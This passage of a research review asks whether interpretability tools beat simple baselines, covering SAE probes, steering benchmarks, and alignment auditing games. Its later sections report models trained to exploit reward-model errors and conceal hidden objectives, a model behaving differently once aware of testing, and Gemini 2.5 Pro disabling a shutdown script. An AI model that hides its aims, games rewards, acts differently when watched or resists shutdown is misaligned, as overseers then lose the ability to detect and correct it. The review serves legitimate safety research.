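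Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, uses a result from this method to argue that neurons are the right parts to study within a layer. If a layer computed with more features than it has neurons, a decomposition should find more pieces than neurons, but VPD, a version of the method that Goodfire applied to a language model, found fewer. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. On this view, studying the residual stream between layers still requires learned directions.

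### An experiment to decide between them

All three kinds of part can have convincing descriptions, so a fair test would compare them on the same model. Supporters of each kind would describe their parts in the same total number of words. A program would then predict the parts' activity from the descriptions alone and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. The score would be the share of the model's original training compute needed to train a model that performs as well as the altered one. The test text would have to come from datasets that nobody had used to write the descriptions, since Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how much the dataset matters.

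The descriptions would also have to predict what happens when researchers switch parts off or turn them up. For SAEs and parameter decomposition, researchers would repeat the whole test from several random starts to check whether the result depends on luck. There would be little reason to do the extra training an SAE requires for those layers unless its features preserved more of the model than neurons did for the same number of words.

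Existing explanations would probably score close to zero on a large model, so researchers would have to begin with small models. Parameter decomposition offers an easier test in the meantime. The simple pieces it can find include the weights of a single neuron. If it kept finding these from different random starts, that would be strong evidence for Cammarata's view, because nothing in the method favors single neurons.

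## Does interpretability beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

An explanation can be true of a network without being useful. To test whether it helps, researchers compare people or programs that have the explanation with others that don't. DARPA's user studies compared systems that explained their decisions with systems that did not. Several other studies made the comparison harder by giving the other group a simpler substitute for the explanation.

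### A confidence score instead of an explanation

Many studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulated eight studies, and in all of them the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

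They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could catch some of the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, chosen by LIME or by an expert, and short written arguments for the logic questions.

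On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when an expert wrote them.

The explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Suppose they raise acceptance by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and by 10 points when it is wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, accuracy gains 0.84 × 2 ≈ 1.7 points and loses 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points, so it barely changes. People still liked the explanations, so a company that surveyed its users would have concluded that they worked. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the most elaborate expert version called the AI's help useful, compared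 with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Photographs against feature visualizations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a neuron responds to. Participants saw reference images that activated a neuron in InceptionV1 either strongly or weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either feature visualizations or, as a baseline, ordinary photographs.

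In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs (chance was 50%). They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In another experiment, with 23 people, participants still did better with photographs when they saw only one reference image (73% against 65%). Experts did no better than laypeople. Using neurons that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially clear made little difference.

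The test somewhat favors photographs, because its question was also about photographs. Feature visualization is supposed to show which part of a picture, such as a bicycle's wheels, is needed to activate a neuron, and the experiment did not measure that. But anyone who labels a neuron wants to predict which ordinary images activate it, and photographs were better for that purpose.

### Detecting harmful requests

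Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of its effort on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in March 2025 it reported a practical test of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model, to recognize harmful requests. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. The researchers expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that uses only a few clean features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

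The baseline, a linear probe on the residual stream, had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature did worse. A classifier with about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests.

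A result from one task may not hold for others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They simulated a researcher who tries five standard methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and reports its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the researcher's options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because the method that does best on validation data is not always the best on test data. Adding SAE probes gave no average gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. On test data that had been changed, for example by translation,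 SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

Kantamneni and Engels had earlier published a hopeful post about SAE probes after a two-week project. The probes' advantage disappeared when they were compared with better baselines, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they called the new results "substantially more negative."

These experiments show that a few hundred or thousand labeled examples were more useful than a dictionary of features learned without labels. This does not mean that looking inside a model is useless, because a linear probe also reads the model's activations.

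### Steering toward a named concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and for steering a model to bring them up. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, which should have favored SAEs. The other methods got 144 labeled examples for each concept. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a response that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero.

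| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is about as simple as an internal method can be. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features using labeled examples instead of descriptions, the detection score rose to 0.917, so bad descriptions were a large part of the problem. But counting words, which requires no access to the model, did about as well.

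Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the steering result. They matched SAE features with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and set the steering strength separately for each feature. In the earlier study, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on Gemma 2 9B and SAEs less than 0.2. On the same model, Jørgensen and Hansen's features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had, but still worse than prompting.

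However, they kept only the best 50 or so matches between features and tags, while Wu and colleagues had to steer toward every concept on their list. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but someone looking for a feature that steers toward a particular concept may not find one. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported in a preliminary note that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether it will steer the model, which could make features that steer well easier to find. Even Jørgensen and Hansen did not recommend steering with features in products, describing it as "*controlled* damage of the subject model".

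### Concepts nobody has named

These tests all began with a concept the researchers could already name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that SAEs have the least to offer in such cases, because anyone who can name a concept can also collect examples of it or put it in a prompt. They thought SAEs were better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

Their main evidence came from a study of what makes people click on headlines, which one of them, Rajiv Movva, conducted with others. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis they could test directly, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives,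 which included prompting a language model for ideas, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. A similar analysis of the human ratings used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work. If it misses a third of the headlines about protests, researchers can still learn from it what to look for and then label the headlines themselves. A monitor built on the same feature would keep missing a third of its cases.

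Peng and colleagues also cited Anthropic's work on how Claude writes rhymes. A feature for "rabbit" was active after Claude wrote a line ending in "grab it" and before it began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that Claude had planned the rhyme, which readers could not have learned from the finished poem alone.

Simple methods can also make discoveries. While preparing their test of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues saw that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. Smith and colleagues thought they might never have noticed this with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated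 an ordinary linear probe. Only the headline study showed SAEs beating other methods at making discoveries, and it was about text rather than the inside of a chatbot.

### The auditing game

Auditors of a dangerous model would also not know in advance what they were looking for. In a study published in March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained the language model not to reveal this objective, then asked four teams to find it.

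All three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the successes largely to the training data. Every team that had the data also had the weights, though, so the game's results can't confirm this. Some of the successful work used SAEs, but Marks later said that searching the data by meaning, without an SAE, was a good baseline. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realized.

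That July, Anthropic had an AI agent play the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic was already using such agents to help audit Claude 4.

Because a single hidden objective is a small sample, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model many times with different tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behavior, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

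With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. In this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Similar tools that generated many prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference on models that learned from example conversations and received the same training against confessing. SAEs helped little on any kind of model, and steering toward honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%. Activation oracles, which answer questions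 in English about a model's activations, were among the better internal tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

These results are partly due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could ignore good evidence from a tool or fail to turn it into the right guess, so a better investigator might make better use of internal tools. The scoring also favors tools that produce many ideas, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the score. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate each wrong guess.

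### Audits of released models

Developers began to include measurements of models' internal activity in pre-release audits. The clearest benefit so far came with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved on Anthropic's existing tests only after researchers suppressed its representation of being tested. The transcripts alone would have made the model look safer. Nanda (2025) pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. Researchers need only two sets of prompts to find a steering direction of this kind, one set that looks like tests and one that doesn't.

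Developers can also address this problem without internal methods by making tests more realistic, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with Petri, its tool for automated behavioral tests. This has the advantage of leaving the model unaltered. But only an internal method can directly show that a model recognized a test without saying so, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. That audit could not show how many such cases the method misses.

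The same month, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, though one that hides its intentions would be harder to catch.

After an incident, investigators already know what a model did and want to know why. Sometimes the model's written reasoning is enough, as it was when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script. Internal readings should be more valuable when a model leaves no written reasoning, but in a real incident investigators have no known answer to check them against. If a feature for concealment is active while a model deletes a log, the model may be hiding something, or it may only be representing that deleting logs can hide things. Investigators can test the first explanation by suppressing the feature and rerunning the task, as Anthropic did with test recognition.

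### When there are no labels

Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from problems where nobody can collect data that isolates the fault. For example, one model might answer with what it believes, and another with what people think is correct. The two models give the same answer to every question whose answer people know, so labeled examples can't train a probe to tell them apart. Someone who could examine the mechanism that produces the answers might still see the difference.

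The available evidence comes from an easier case. Marks and colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender features by hand, without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too.

So far, interpretability has shown an advantage in generating hypotheses about text and in revealing that a model has recognized it is being tested. When people make decisions with an AI, explanations have not improved accuracy more than a confidence score does. SAEs have not beaten simple methods at detecting or steering toward concepts that people can name, and internal tools have helped find planted behaviors only in the easier models. Researchers cannot compare the methods on the most important case for safety, a capable model that developed hidden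 aims without anyone planting them, because they have no confirmed example.
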